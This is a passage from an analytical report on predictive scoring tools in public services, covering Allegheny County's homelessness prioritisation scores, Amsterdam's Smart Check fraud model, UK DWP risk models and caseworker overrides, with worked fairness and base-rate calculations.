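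AHA clearly beats VI-SPDAT on these measures. However, the outcomes come from the same kinds of records as the inputs. Someone who spends the year in a tent and never meets an outreach worker counts as not homeless. If AHA gives her a low score, the county's test will count that score as correct. This kind of test cannot detect the mistake that worries critics most, a low score for someone who needs help and avoids public services.

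Deaths are a better check because the county records them whether or not the person sought help. Allegheny County DHS reports that the 10 percent of clients with the highest predicted risk were 2.09 times as likely to die within 12 months as the rest (95 percent confidence interval 1.57 to 2.60). The models had not been trained to predict death. The result is good evidence that the score reflects real danger as well as a tendency to use services, though it comes from an earlier version of AHA.

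VI-SPDAT's poor results seem to come from how it scores clients' answers rather than from the answers themselves. The Centre's researchers took clients' answers from VI-SPDAT interviews, dropped 39 questions that caseworkers disliked asking or that were repetitive, and fitted new weights to predict the three harms that AHA then covered. VI-SPDAT had AUCs of 0.57 to 0.59 for these harms. The reweighted answers, with a few demographic details added, reached 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.74 to 0.84 for the records.

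Those ranges may overstate how well both new models predict, because the data included cases the researchers had used to build them. On cases held back for testing, the component models that used answers had AUCs 3 to 11 percentage points below those that used records. Even so, most of VI-SPDAT's weakness seems to have come from its formula. Records predict these harms better than clients' answers do, but by much less than a comparison with VI-SPDAT suggests.

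### When the score doesn't fit the client

Clients cannot opt out of AHA. The county uses it whenever it has enough data, because it believes AHA assesses the risk of harm better than the old questionnaire. If the score seems to conflict with what a client has told the caseworker, staff can discuss the case, which the county calls case conferencing, and give the client priority anyway.

The other route is Alt-AHA, a survey that grew out of the reweighted questionnaire and also produces a score from 1 to 10. Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024) report in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* that caseworkers must use it when there is too little data, when the client has moved to the county in the past 90 days or has not lived there consistently, and when the client is fleeing domestic violence. Caseworkers sometimes use it in other cases too, and must record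 a reason. In those cases the client has two scores, and the higher one counts.

This rule protects a client whose records make their situation look better than it is. Clients can't lose their place by answering the survey, so they have no need to refuse it out of fear. But each client who moves up makes somebody else wait longer.

Taking the higher score also raises some clients' results by chance. If two scores are unrelated and each gives a 10 to one client in ten, a client with both has a 19 percent chance (1 − 0.9²) of getting at least one 10. But a client with few records may start with an AHA score that is too low, so the second score may make up for a disadvantage. The scores alone don't show how much of the rise is correction and how much is chance.

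The test for thin data is crude. A single client passes it if the county created their identification number at least 90 days ago. A person who used one service years ago and has avoided the county ever since would pass with almost nothing in their file. The test also can't detect records that are plentiful but wrong.

The county estimated that about 5 percent of clients would have too little data for AHA. In the data that Cheng and colleagues studied, caseworkers gave the survey in 399 of 2,219 assessments (18 percent) after AHA's introduction. Some of these clients had enough data for AHA, and the study covered only single adults, but use of the survey is evidently not rare.

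Alt-AHA uses clients' own answers, but it has no question about what they need. The version for adults without young children has 27 questions, including how often the person has been to an emergency room or spent a night in jail in the past six months, whether they owe money, and whether they have activities they look forward to. The developers chose questions whose answers helped predict the same harms that AHA predicts. A client who wants to explain why a shelter is unbearable, or why a particular kind of home would help, depends on the caseworker to listen and take the matter further.

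Since the 2025 update, homelessness has made up half of the AHA score, but the survey's AUC for homelessness is only 0.55, little better than chance. The county still describes the two scores as comparable, though they probably aren't for a client whose main danger is another year on the street.

### How often the two scores agree

Cheng and colleagues analysed 6,542 assessments of single Black and white adults from January 2018 to March 2022, so their results concern AHA before the update. One of them led AHA's development and another had worked part-time for the county department. The county could comment on the draft but could not block publication. The findings are not especially favourable to the tool, which makes these ties less worrying.

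For clients assessed before August 2020, the researchers calculated the AHA score each would have received and compared it with the client's VI-SPDAT score. The rank correlation was 0.22, where 1 would mean that both tools put the clients in the same order and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated. The tools therefore ranked the clients very differently, although both were supposed to find the most vulnerable people.

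The Centre's 2020 simulation allocated 415 places for single people and young people, first with VI-SPDAT scores and then with AHA scores, and kept the other rules the same. Only 176 people got a place both times. The other 239 places, more than half of the total, went to different people depending on the tool. The people who gained a place under AHA had much higher AHA scores than those who lost one, but ranking by AHA scores would produce that difference anyway, so it cannot show which group needed the homes more.

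After August 2020, the AHA and Alt-AHA scores of clients who received both had a correlation of −0.02, so the first score didn't help predict the second for the people whose cases the county most needed a second opinion on. Most of these clients took the survey because their records were thin or a caseworker had doubts about them, and a score calculated from an almost empty file contains little information. The result therefore doesn't show that records and answers would be unrelated for clients with long histories.

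The survey usually helped, and its score replaced the AHA score for more than three-quarters of the 399 clients who took it. The paper's text gives the number as 370, but its summary table implies about 314 (8.0 percent of 1,141 Black clients and 20.7 percent of 1,078 white clients). The 314 looks like the safer figure because the same table's percentages for everyone who took the survey do add up to 399.

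White clients took the survey in 24.5 percent of assessments, compared with 11.8 percent for Black clients. The reasons caseworkers recorded explain part of the gap. For both groups, they often wrote that the client had not lived consistently in the county or that there was too little data. Another main reason for white clients was that they had used few services, and for Black clients that they had no identification number when they first made contact.

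Little use of services does not make the survey compulsory. Caseworkers who cited it as their reason for giving the survey seem to have suspected that a client's score was low because records were missing, not because the client was safe. Black clients had more complete records on average, so they had fewer opportunities to raise their scores this way. Among everyone who took the survey, 30.0 percent of white clients and 15.4 percent of Black clients later enrolled with a housing provider. Differences in eligibility, such as chronic homelessness, may account for some of this gap, and the sample was too small for a firm conclusion once the researchers adjusted for them.

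### What caseworkers and homeless people noticed

Correlations can't show why a score seemed wrong to the people involved. Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, asked 21 of them: four county workers who did street outreach and ran assessments, five non-profit service staff, and 12 people who were or had been homeless. The researchers gave the tool a pseudonym, but their description matches AHA before the update. They explained how it worked with comic strips, stopping at each design choice to ask what the participant would do before showing what the developers had done.

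Several participants objected to how the tool treats a lack of records. "The lack of engaging in a service is not a lack of need," said one county worker, who described a person who goes to the emergency room every week, then stops and moves into a tent. The records would show fewer visits, though the person's health was probably worse.

People who had been homeless explained why someone might stay away from hospitals. One man went to hospital in so much pain that he could hardly move. Staff searched him three times, apparently because his file suggested he might have drugs, and he left. A woman said that staff had suspected her of wanting free opioids, which delayed her cancer treatment. Hospital records had made these patients less likely to get care, and missing care could then make them look less needy to the county. A medical worker was most concerned about people who eat from rubbish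 bins and are never admitted to a psychiatric hospital.

Participants also named groups whose files would probably contain little information: young adults, people who had only just become homeless, patients of free clinics that keep no shared records, and victims of domestic violence who give false details so that their abuser can't find them. Old records could also mislead. One woman had first needed help because she had grown up in foster care and had no family, but now she was ill and unable to work. She had called the county to update her information and couldn't reach anyone.

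The most direct conflict between a score and a client's situation concerned a man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years. AHA gave him a 3. The county worker handling his case described having to work very hard to get him any help, through a special request for priority. Another option was Alt-AHA, but the same worker said that staff were "really not supposed to do that". This account is hard to reconcile with the county's assurance that staff can always act when a score doesn't match what a client has told them. A right to depart from a score helps clients less if using it takes unusual effort or annoys a supervisor.

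Not everyone thought that trusting clients' answers more would solve the problem. One man who had been homeless said he got in because he was a good test taker. A county worker said that some clients underestimate how vulnerable they are, particularly when they are mentally ill. Such a client could answer a survey honestly and still do worse than one who answers strategically.

These accounts can't show how often AHA misjudges people, because the group was small and the researchers recruited many of its members through outreach services, which work mainly with people who avoid institutions. But the cases are specific, and they describe a kind of error that wouldn't appear in the county's accuracy figures.

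### Is predicted harm the same thing as need?

When the county introduced AHA, it based its waiting list rules partly on the principle that the AHA score and a history of chronic homelessness measure need. The accuracy figures can't justify that principle, because they show only how well the score predicts certain events, not whether the people most likely to experience those events most need a home.

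The county has a reasonable case for using the score. It cannot house everyone, and some people will come to serious harm if they stay homeless. Jail, psychiatric admissions and repeated emergencies are bad for the person. The county can observe these events for thousands of people, and it applies the same measure to a client who tells their story well and to one who can hardly speak. The higher death rate among top scorers suggests that these events are connected with serious danger. If the county dropped the score, it would need another way to choose, and one alternative, VI-SPDAT, was worse at identifying who was at risk for each of the harms tested.

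Critics answer that the harms were chosen because the county had data on them. Violence, sexual exploitation and fear leave few usable records. A service provider told Kuo and colleagues that someone with years of experience on the street could be far safer there than a 25-year-old woman who had just arrived, but that the tool would give the woman a very low score. This provider thought the system makes people wait on the street until they have suffered enough to qualify. Another provider noticed that the predicted events are also expensive for public institutions, and suspected that the tool measures costs to the county more than harm to clients.

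The suspicion about costs is hard to prove, since an event can be both expensive and terrible. The developers gave other reasons for their choice of outcomes, and they dropped a fourth outcome, the use of addiction services, partly because seeking treatment can be a good sign. The objection about missing harms is stronger, and the county partly accepts it. The county has no adequate record of domestic violence, so it relies on clients' own accounts, asking every client whether they are homeless because of it and reserving some places for those who say yes.

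The choice of which harms to predict also has large effects. In 2020 the Centre tried to predict future homelessness and gave up. The people its trial models ranked highest were no more likely to die than others, and the researchers concluded that people who appear in the records as homeless for a long time are probably not the worst off. However, the estimates were imprecise, and people have to stay alive to keep appearing in shelter records. Without a homelessness component, AHA was barely better than chance at predicting homelessness, with an AUC of 0.54. The 2025 update brought homelessness back and gave it half of the points. Death rates among clients who scored 8 to 10 hardly changed, at 4.4 percent with the new model and 4.5 percent with the old one, so the feared shift away from people at high risk of death has not happened so far.

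It lowered women's share of the single clients who scored 10, and so come first, from 30 to 23 percent, because 38 percent of men and 26 percent of women had homelessness recorded in the year after an assessment. Those percentages count only shelter stays and contacts with outreach teams, so they can't distinguish women who found a home from women who slept on a friend's floor or went back to a violent partner. Outside auditors had already found in 2020 that the first model slightly under-protected women, which Allegheny County DHS acknowledged at the time.

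Even a perfect prediction of harm would not measure how much housing would help. Allegheny County DHS's *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* (2023) describes the aim as helping those who have the highest need and would benefit most, but these can be different people. AHA estimates a client's risk of harm without housing, while the benefit of housing is the amount by which it would lower that risk. If housing would lower one client's risk from 60 to 50 percent and another's from 40 to 10 percent, AHA would put the first client ahead, although the second would benefit three times as much.

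For homelessness, the county answers this by citing evidence that its housing programmes almost eliminate the risk of becoming homeless again, so *r*₁ is close to zero and the client with the highest risk also gains the most. This reasoning doesn't automatically apply to jail or psychiatric care, which make up part of the other half of the score. Even for homelessness, it depends on clients getting a suitable place. A county worker told Kuo and colleagues that some people who scored 10 had gone into programmes with less support, because those had more vacancies, and had traumatic experiences there. Their scores had correctly identified them as high-risk but didn't show what kind of help they needed.

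## How often are the tools wrong, and about whom?

Welfare offices that use predictive models to choose whom to investigate often don't know how many clients they flag by mistake. Rotterdam told journalists that it had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and CNAF, the French national agency for family benefits, had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam did run such tests, and it shared its code and error figures with the journalists, who analysed them in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

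A mistaken flag can lead to an investigation, which may be distressing and delay payment, whereas a low AHA score in Allegheny County only moves a client down a waiting list.

### Rotterdam's risk score

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a predictive model to score people on income support and decide whom to investigate. The developers had trained it on data from 12,707 past investigations, including caseworkers' impressions. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the model ranked people partly by their clothing and their fluency in Dutch. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) adds that a client who seemed shy to the social worker scored worse.

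The journalists' reconstruction showed that the model was biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch, but a higher score for a group doesn't show how often the model was wrong about that group. To find out, the city would have had to compare scores with the results of investigations, including investigations of people with low scores. The language data may even have helped to predict real mistakes by clients, since people who struggle with Dutch can also struggle with a Dutch form. Clients who make mistakes for that reason need help with the form rather than an investigation.

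Smaller councils used other software. DutchNews.nl (2018) reported that half of 100 people flagged by one such tool were cheating. That would be a good result if only a few percent of all clients cheated, because random checks would then find far fewer. The figure does not include how many honest clients the tool cleared or how many cheats it missed.

### How Smart Check worked

When Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019, a caseworker read each application for income support and sent suspicious ones to the investigations department. Investigators could ask for bank statements, summon the client to a meeting or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator,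 said that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million.

The model used 15 features, or pieces of data about the application, including the client's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal a client's ethnic background. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that adds up separate contributions from the features, so a person can see what raised or lowered a score. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

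A score above 0.56 led to further checks, not a refusal. According to *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry for the model in the Dutch algorithm register, one employee then checked whether the case deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit.

### The clients' council objects

In autumn 2021, city employees presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent clients' interests. In response to the council's feedback, the city reduced the number of variables in the model and dropped some that could introduce bias, including age.

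The council still opposed the project, writing in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so running an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal.

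The council's 3 percent figure was a stronger argument than this reply suggests, because when few applications contain fraud, even a fairly accurate tool will mostly flag honest people. But the figure covers only fraud, while Smart Check also looked for serious mistakes, which are more common. The argument also applies to caseworkers who screen every application for suspicious signs. Council member Anke van der Vliet accepted this, saying the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory.

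### The first test and the correction

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the clients. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30 percent more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 percent more often than women. The developers had withheld nationality and gender from the model, but other features can correlate with them.

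To correct the bias by nationality, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases that deserved investigation counted for less if the client had a non-Western nationality and for more if the client had a Western one. The opposite applied to cases that did not deserve investigation. This weakened the link in the retraining data between features common among non-Western clients and deserving investigation.

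On the test data, the correction almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western clients. In internal tests, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the correction had made the model more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents. The city hadn't noticed because it hadn't checked for bias against parents.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that correcting the average for people with a migration background would not guarantee fairness to women with a migration background, or to such women in particular neighbourhoods. A city can check more combinations of traits, but each one contains fewer people, so the results become less reliable.

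### The pilot and the reversed bias

Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications in a pilot from June to August 2023. The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the model flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and about the same share of its flags proved justified.

The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and it wrongly flagged Dutch clients more often than others. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

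Lighthouse Reports had a simple explanation for the excess flags, but not for the new bias. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold of 0.56 was too low for real applications, and that raising it could easily have solved the problem of excess flags.

Chance may have contributed to the reversal. In an invented example, if the model wrongly flagged 110 of 800 women and 90 of 800 men, the number for women would be 22 percent higher. Even if the model were equally likely to flag both groups wrongly, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in eight. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. A longer pilot might have settled the question, and some of the team wanted another year, but it would have exposed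 more clients to investigations prompted by a model that had so far shown no advantage.

The Municipality of Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the tool as out of use but still lists fairer treatment and fewer unnecessary investigations among the advantages of the new approach. A client who relied on the entry would learn which benefits the city had expected but not what happened.

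### Three ways to count a false positive

A false positive is a client whom the tool flags although nothing is wrong. Measuring how common these mistakes are requires a comparison group, and the choice of group can change which clients seem to be treated worse. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model, before the correction. The counts, rounded to whole people, come from applying Lighthouse's percentages to 1,000 clients in each group.

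| Measure | Comparison group | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Clients with no problem | 137 of 530 (25.86%) | 177 of 403 (43.88%) |
| False discovery rate | Clients the model flagged | 137 of 346 (39.60%) | 177 of 530 (33.33%) |
| False positive share | All clients in the group | 137 of 1,000 (13.70%) | 177 of 1,000 (17.68%) |

Here a "problem" means that the application deserved further investigation. It need not mean fraud.

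The model was much more likely to flag a non-Dutch client with nothing wrong than a Dutch client in the same position. But among the clients it flagged, it was wrong more often about those who were Dutch.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on efficiency. This makes sense for a city designing a policy, but the false discovery rate is more useful to a caseworker whose flagged client insists that everything is in order, because it is the chance that a flag is wrong.

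The city could not have equalised all three measures. The groups had different base rates, meaning the share of clients with a problem. The table implies 47 percent for Dutch clients and 60 percent for non-Dutch clients. If *p* is the base rate, then:

false positive share = (1 − *p*) × false positive rate

If the model had the same false positive rate, 25.86 percent, for both groups, it would wrongly flag 137 of every 1,000 Dutch clients but only 104 of every 1,000 non-Dutch clients, because a smaller share of non-Dutch clients have nothing wrong. If the city instead equalised the share of all clients wrongly flagged, at 137 per 1,000, the false positive rate for non-Dutch clients would be 137 out of the 403 with nothing wrong, or 34 percent. The model would then meet the city's definition of fairness, but a non-Dutch client with nothing wrong would be more likely to be flagged than a Dutch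 one.

Requiring an equal false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who are flagged wrongly, creates another conflict. If the model also wrongly flags 137 of every 1,000 clients in both groups, it must flag 346 per 1,000 in each group and be right about 209. It would then have to be worse at finding problems among non-Dutch clients, because those 209 are 35 percent of the non-Dutch clients with a problem and 44 percent of the Dutch ones.

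A model that makes fewer mistakes overall can improve on several measures at once, and one that never flagged anybody wrongly would score zero on all three. Lighthouse Reports' conclusion that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another is therefore too strong. The conflict is over how to distribute the mistakes that remain.

The base rates are also uncertain because they depend on human judgements about which applications deserved investigation, and the city admitted that these could be subjective. If staff judged non-Dutch clients more harshly, the 60 percent figure is too high, and some flags counted as correct in the table were mistakes.

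### What a flag means when problems are rare

The false discovery rate of about 40 percent for Dutch clients came from data in which almost half of the clients had a problem. Where fewer clients have a problem, a flag from the same model is much more likely to be wrong.

The Dutch figures imply that the model found about 44 percent of problem cases (209 of 470) and wrongly flagged about 26 percent of applications that were in order. At those rates, if 70 of 1,000 applications (7 percent) had a problem, the model would find about 31 of them and wrongly flag about 240 of the other 930. Only about 11 percent of its flags (31 of 271) would be right.

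| Applications with a problem, per 1,000 | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 470 | 209 | 137 | 60% |
| 70 | 31 | 240 | 11% |
| 30 | 13 | 251 | 5% |

The last row uses the council's figure of 3 percent. The model distinguishes problem cases from others equally well in every row. Someone who tested it only on data like those in the first row could therefore badly overestimate the value of a flag.

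The 7 percent is an assumption made for convenience, based on the share of people whom caseworkers flagged. The true share with a problem could be higher or lower. Smart Check almost certainly did better than 11 percent in the pilot, where its flags proved right about as often as caseworkers' did. The city had retrained the model by then.

The score itself needs the same correction, because 0.56 is easy to misread as a 56 percent chance of a problem. Suppose it did mean that in training data where half of the cases had a problem, and the only difference in real life is that 7 percent do. A client with that score would then have about a 9 percent chance of a problem. A caseworker can't make this correction without knowing the base rate.

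### How a document should change the estimate

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the number of cases with a problem compared with the number without one:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if there is a problem ÷ chance of the evidence if there is none)

Before the tool runs, the odds that a case in the illustration has a problem are 70 to 930. The tool flags 44 percent of cases with a problem and 26 percent of cases without one, so a flag is only weak evidence of a problem. It multiplies the odds by about 1.7, which gives the 31 to 240 above.

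Suppose the client from the invented example now applies for income support, and a tool with these error rates flags the application. For simplicity, assume the only possible problem is that the ex-partner still lives in the home. The client brings the ex-partner's new lease. Assume also that 80 percent of truthful clients could produce such a lease, and that 10 percent of untruthful clients could too, perhaps because the ex-partner rents a flat but rarely sleeps there.

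The lease divides the odds of a problem by eight. Among the flagged clients, about 3 of the 31 with a problem would have a lease, compared with 192 of the 240 without a problem. For a flagged client who has a lease, the chance of a problem falls from 11 percent to under 2 percent. A caseworker who still treated the client as a suspect because of the flag would be giving it more weight than the lease, which is stronger evidence.

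If the client can't produce a lease, the chance of a problem rises to 37 percent. About 28 of the 31 clients with a problem can't produce a lease, but neither can 48 of the 240 clients without a problem. The caseworker has good reason to ask more questions, but the client is still more likely than not to be telling the truth. The ex-partner may be sleeping on a friend's sofa, or may refuse to send the lease.

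A document lowers the odds of a problem only if clients with a problem are less likely to have the document than clients without one. Almost anyone could write a note saying that their partner has left, so it would change little. The remaining chance of a problem also depends on the base rate. If 47 percent of clients had a problem, the same lease would leave a 16 percent chance of one, which might justify a home visit.

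Caseworkers won't know these percentages exactly, and the calculation assumes that the lease is as informative for flagged clients as for others. A rough estimate still helps them compare a flag with a document when a fact is in dispute.

### The British trial

In November 2026, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) confirmed that it was testing a machine learning model to help select claims for Targeted Case Reviews. These reviews check whether people are getting the right amount of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that staff will still make the decisions and that DWP intends to keep some of the selection criteria secret.

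As a baseline, existing reviews found errors in 20 percent of the claims reviewed in 2024-25, compared with the 24 percent DWP had expected (National Audit Office, *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error*, 2025). About four in five of the clients reviewed therefore had a correct claim. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson interviewed 22 people who had been reviewed, and question whether the process can remain fair as it expands to millions of clients (*Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, 2026).

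If the model raises the 20 percent substantially, DWP could find the same number of errors while troubling fewer people. But the model could still often select people from one group by mistake, and the improved average would not show this. DWP's experience with an older model shows why it should publish results by group.

The older model screens requests for advances, which are early payments to people who have just claimed Universal Credit. Requests that it rates as high-risk go to staff, who approve or refuse them. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares groups by how often the model referred their requests in 2024-25 and how often those referrals were correct. It counts a referral as correct if staff then refused the advance. A value of 1 means no difference from the comparison group.

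| Group | Comparison group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The clearest problem concerns people aged 55 to 65. The model referred them almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but those referrals were much less likely to be correct. DWP acknowledged that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups and decided to retrain it.

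Whether the model is unfair to non-UK nationals depends on the measure. It referred them 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, but staff confirmed about the same proportion of referrals in both groups. The disparity is therefore almost zero by the false discovery rate but large by Amsterdam's measure, the false positive share. If the same proportion of referrals are wrong in both groups, the group referred 2.27 times as often is also wrongly referred 2.27 times as often. For the original Smart Check, the equivalent figure for non-Dutch clients was about 1.3.

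A wrong DWP referral that staff corrected did less harm than an investigation in Amsterdam. When staff approved an advance after a referral, the client typically got the money one day later than clients whom no fraud control had selected. Staff did not know which requests the model had flagged, and DWP mixed in some low-risk requests. Their decisions are therefore a better check on the model than decisions by people who know that a tool has flagged the client, though staff can still refuse an advance by mistake.

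The researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab who criticised the new trial said that earlier DWP tools had disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and non-UK nationals. The figures for advances support this for age and nationality, but the model referred people who reported an illness much less often than it referred others. DWP could not measure differences by race or sex because too few flagged clients had answered its optional equality questions.

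DWP also reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraudulent requests as a random sample. That shows the model is useful but doesn't give its error rate, which also depends on how common fraud is. If 2 percent of requests in the random sample were fraudulent, about 6 percent of the model's referrals would be right, and if 20 percent were, 58 percent would be.

The department does not know the exact share of requests that are fraudulent. Its permanent secretary at the time explained in a letter to MPs that it had no formal programme to measure this (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). Over three years, staff had refused around 7,000 requests after referrals by the model, which directly saved less than £5 million.

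In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and how the results differed between groups. The minister gave no figures and replied that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That reply can be true even if a model selects advance requests or claims for a person to review. The difference between a review and an investigation may not matter much to a client who has to send in bank statements.

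### Mistakes by officials

People also make mistakes without these models. Each year DWP estimates their cost by checking a sample of claims. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts overpayments caused by official error at £1.1 billion in 2025-26 and underpayments at £1.2 billion, each about 0.4 percent of spending on benefits and the state pension. Official error includes delays and wrong assessments by DWP, local authorities or the tax office.

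Those percentages are not comparable with Smart Check's. They measure money, so one large mistake can count for more than many small ones. They cover final payments rather than suspicions, so an official who investigates an honest client and then pays the right amount adds nothing to the total. Officials also use computers for much of the work.

DWP and its auditor also disagree about who is responsible for some of these errors. When clients fail to declare income from another benefit, DWP sometimes records a claimant error, even though its own records show that income. The auditor thinks these should count as official errors. DWP overpaid £62 million by failing to take such income into account across the benefits it measured in 2025-26. A model trained on these labels would attribute errors to clients even when DWP could have prevented them by checking its own records.

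Amsterdam compared caseworkers and a model more directly, by testing both the caseworkers' screening and Smart Check for bias. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, whereas the original model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch nationals. During the pilot, the model's bias came to resemble the caseworkers'. But the model had replaced their first screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications.

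Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping it meant going back to a process that was also biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

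Berkers and Chen are right that the caseworkers' bias needed attention. But the pilot gave Amsterdam little reason to keep Smart Check. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, found problems no more reliably, and was also biased. By going back to caseworkers, the city could expect to investigate fewer people, with about the same chance of finding a problem in each case.

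## What do caseworkers do when they doubt the tool?

A caseworker who thinks a recommendation is wrong can override it by recording a different decision. Overrides are the easiest response to count because the software usually logs them. But caseworkers can also change the data the tool uses, ask a colleague or supervisor for support, or follow the recommendation anyway.

### How often caseworkers override

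Override rates for municipal income support tools are hard to find. The best-documented figure comes from a national employment services scheme in Poland, which local job centres used from 2014 until the government decided to abolish it by the end of 2019. Software sorted every unemployed person into one of three profiles using the answers to 24 questions. It filled in eight answers from data the office already held, such as age, sex and length of unemployment. A counsellor interviewed the person and chose the other answers from fixed lists. About a third of people went into the third profile, for those furthest from a job, and could get almost none of the usual help.

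Counsellors were allowed to change the profile, and did so in 0.58 percent of profiling cases, or about one in 170, according to ministry figures quoted by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Yet 49.3 percent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, which is consistent with the low overall rate if nearly all of them did it very rarely. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. If each counsellor profiled that many people once, 0.58 percent would be an average of between one and two changes per counsellor.

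Changing the computer's answer took the counsellor time and carried some risk. They had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a warning that it registered all changes. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, staff also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned the decision. Many offices treated the computer's answer as final, while others treated it as one part of a broader assessment.

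Staff rarely overrode the tool, even though many job centres were dissatisfied with it. In a government evaluation, 44 percent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted the system changed. Overrides also didn't always favour the client. Training materials told counsellors that they could change a profile if a person's attitude didn't seem to match their answers, so counsellors could also override the tool out of suspicion.

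More recent figures don't measure how often caseworkers override a tool. In *Better Together?* (2025), an American field experiment in child protection, staff could choose whether to look at an algorithm's assessment before deciding which families to investigate. They consulted it in at least 73 percent of decisions, but someone who consults a tool may still decide against it. Allegheny County used the Alt-AHA survey in 18 percent of assessments, but this isn't an override rate either, because the survey was compulsory for many of those clients. Outside welfare, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a critical review, notes that judges across the United States regularly depart from algorithmic advice.

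An overall rate also does not show which recommendations staff react to. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of discussions among American child welfare caseworkers. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When their own decision differed from the score, they said the algorithm put too much weight on old data and particular risk factors. They may well have been right, since administrative records describe the past. But a caseworker could make that objection in almost any case, so it is a much weaker reason for an override than a specific fact the tool has missed.

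### Overrides as a limited budget

An override can use up something the caseworker will need later. A supervisor may tolerate two exceptions a month but not ten, and a housing place given to one household is unavailable to the next. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) treats this as a budgeting problem, in which a caseworker makes a fixed number of decisions and can override the tool in only a limited number of them.

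In each period of their model, two households compete for one place. The default rule gives it to the household that is worse off. The caseworker can override the rule and has a reason to do so if the other household would benefit more. The gain from the override is the difference between the two benefits. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) points out that the same tension between helping those at highest risk and helping those who would benefit most arises when an employment service assigns jobseekers to programmes.

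The caseworker can see the gain in the present case but not in later ones. The best policy is a threshold rule:

override now if gain ≥ *V*(*τ* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*τ* − 1, *k* − 1)

Here *τ* is the number of decisions left, including the present one, and *k* is the number of overrides left. *V* is the total welfare the caseworker can expect from the decisions still to come. The right-hand side is therefore the value of keeping one more override for later.

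Suppose a caseworker has two decisions to make and can override the default only once. Overriding brings no gain in half of all cases and an average gain of 10 in the other half. A caseworker who saves the override will use it on the second decision for any gain, because it is worthless afterwards. Saving it is therefore worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average. The caseworker should use it on the first decision only for a gain above 5 (at exactly 5, it makes no difference). If the first case offers a gain of 4, it is better to follow the default, even though an override would do some good.

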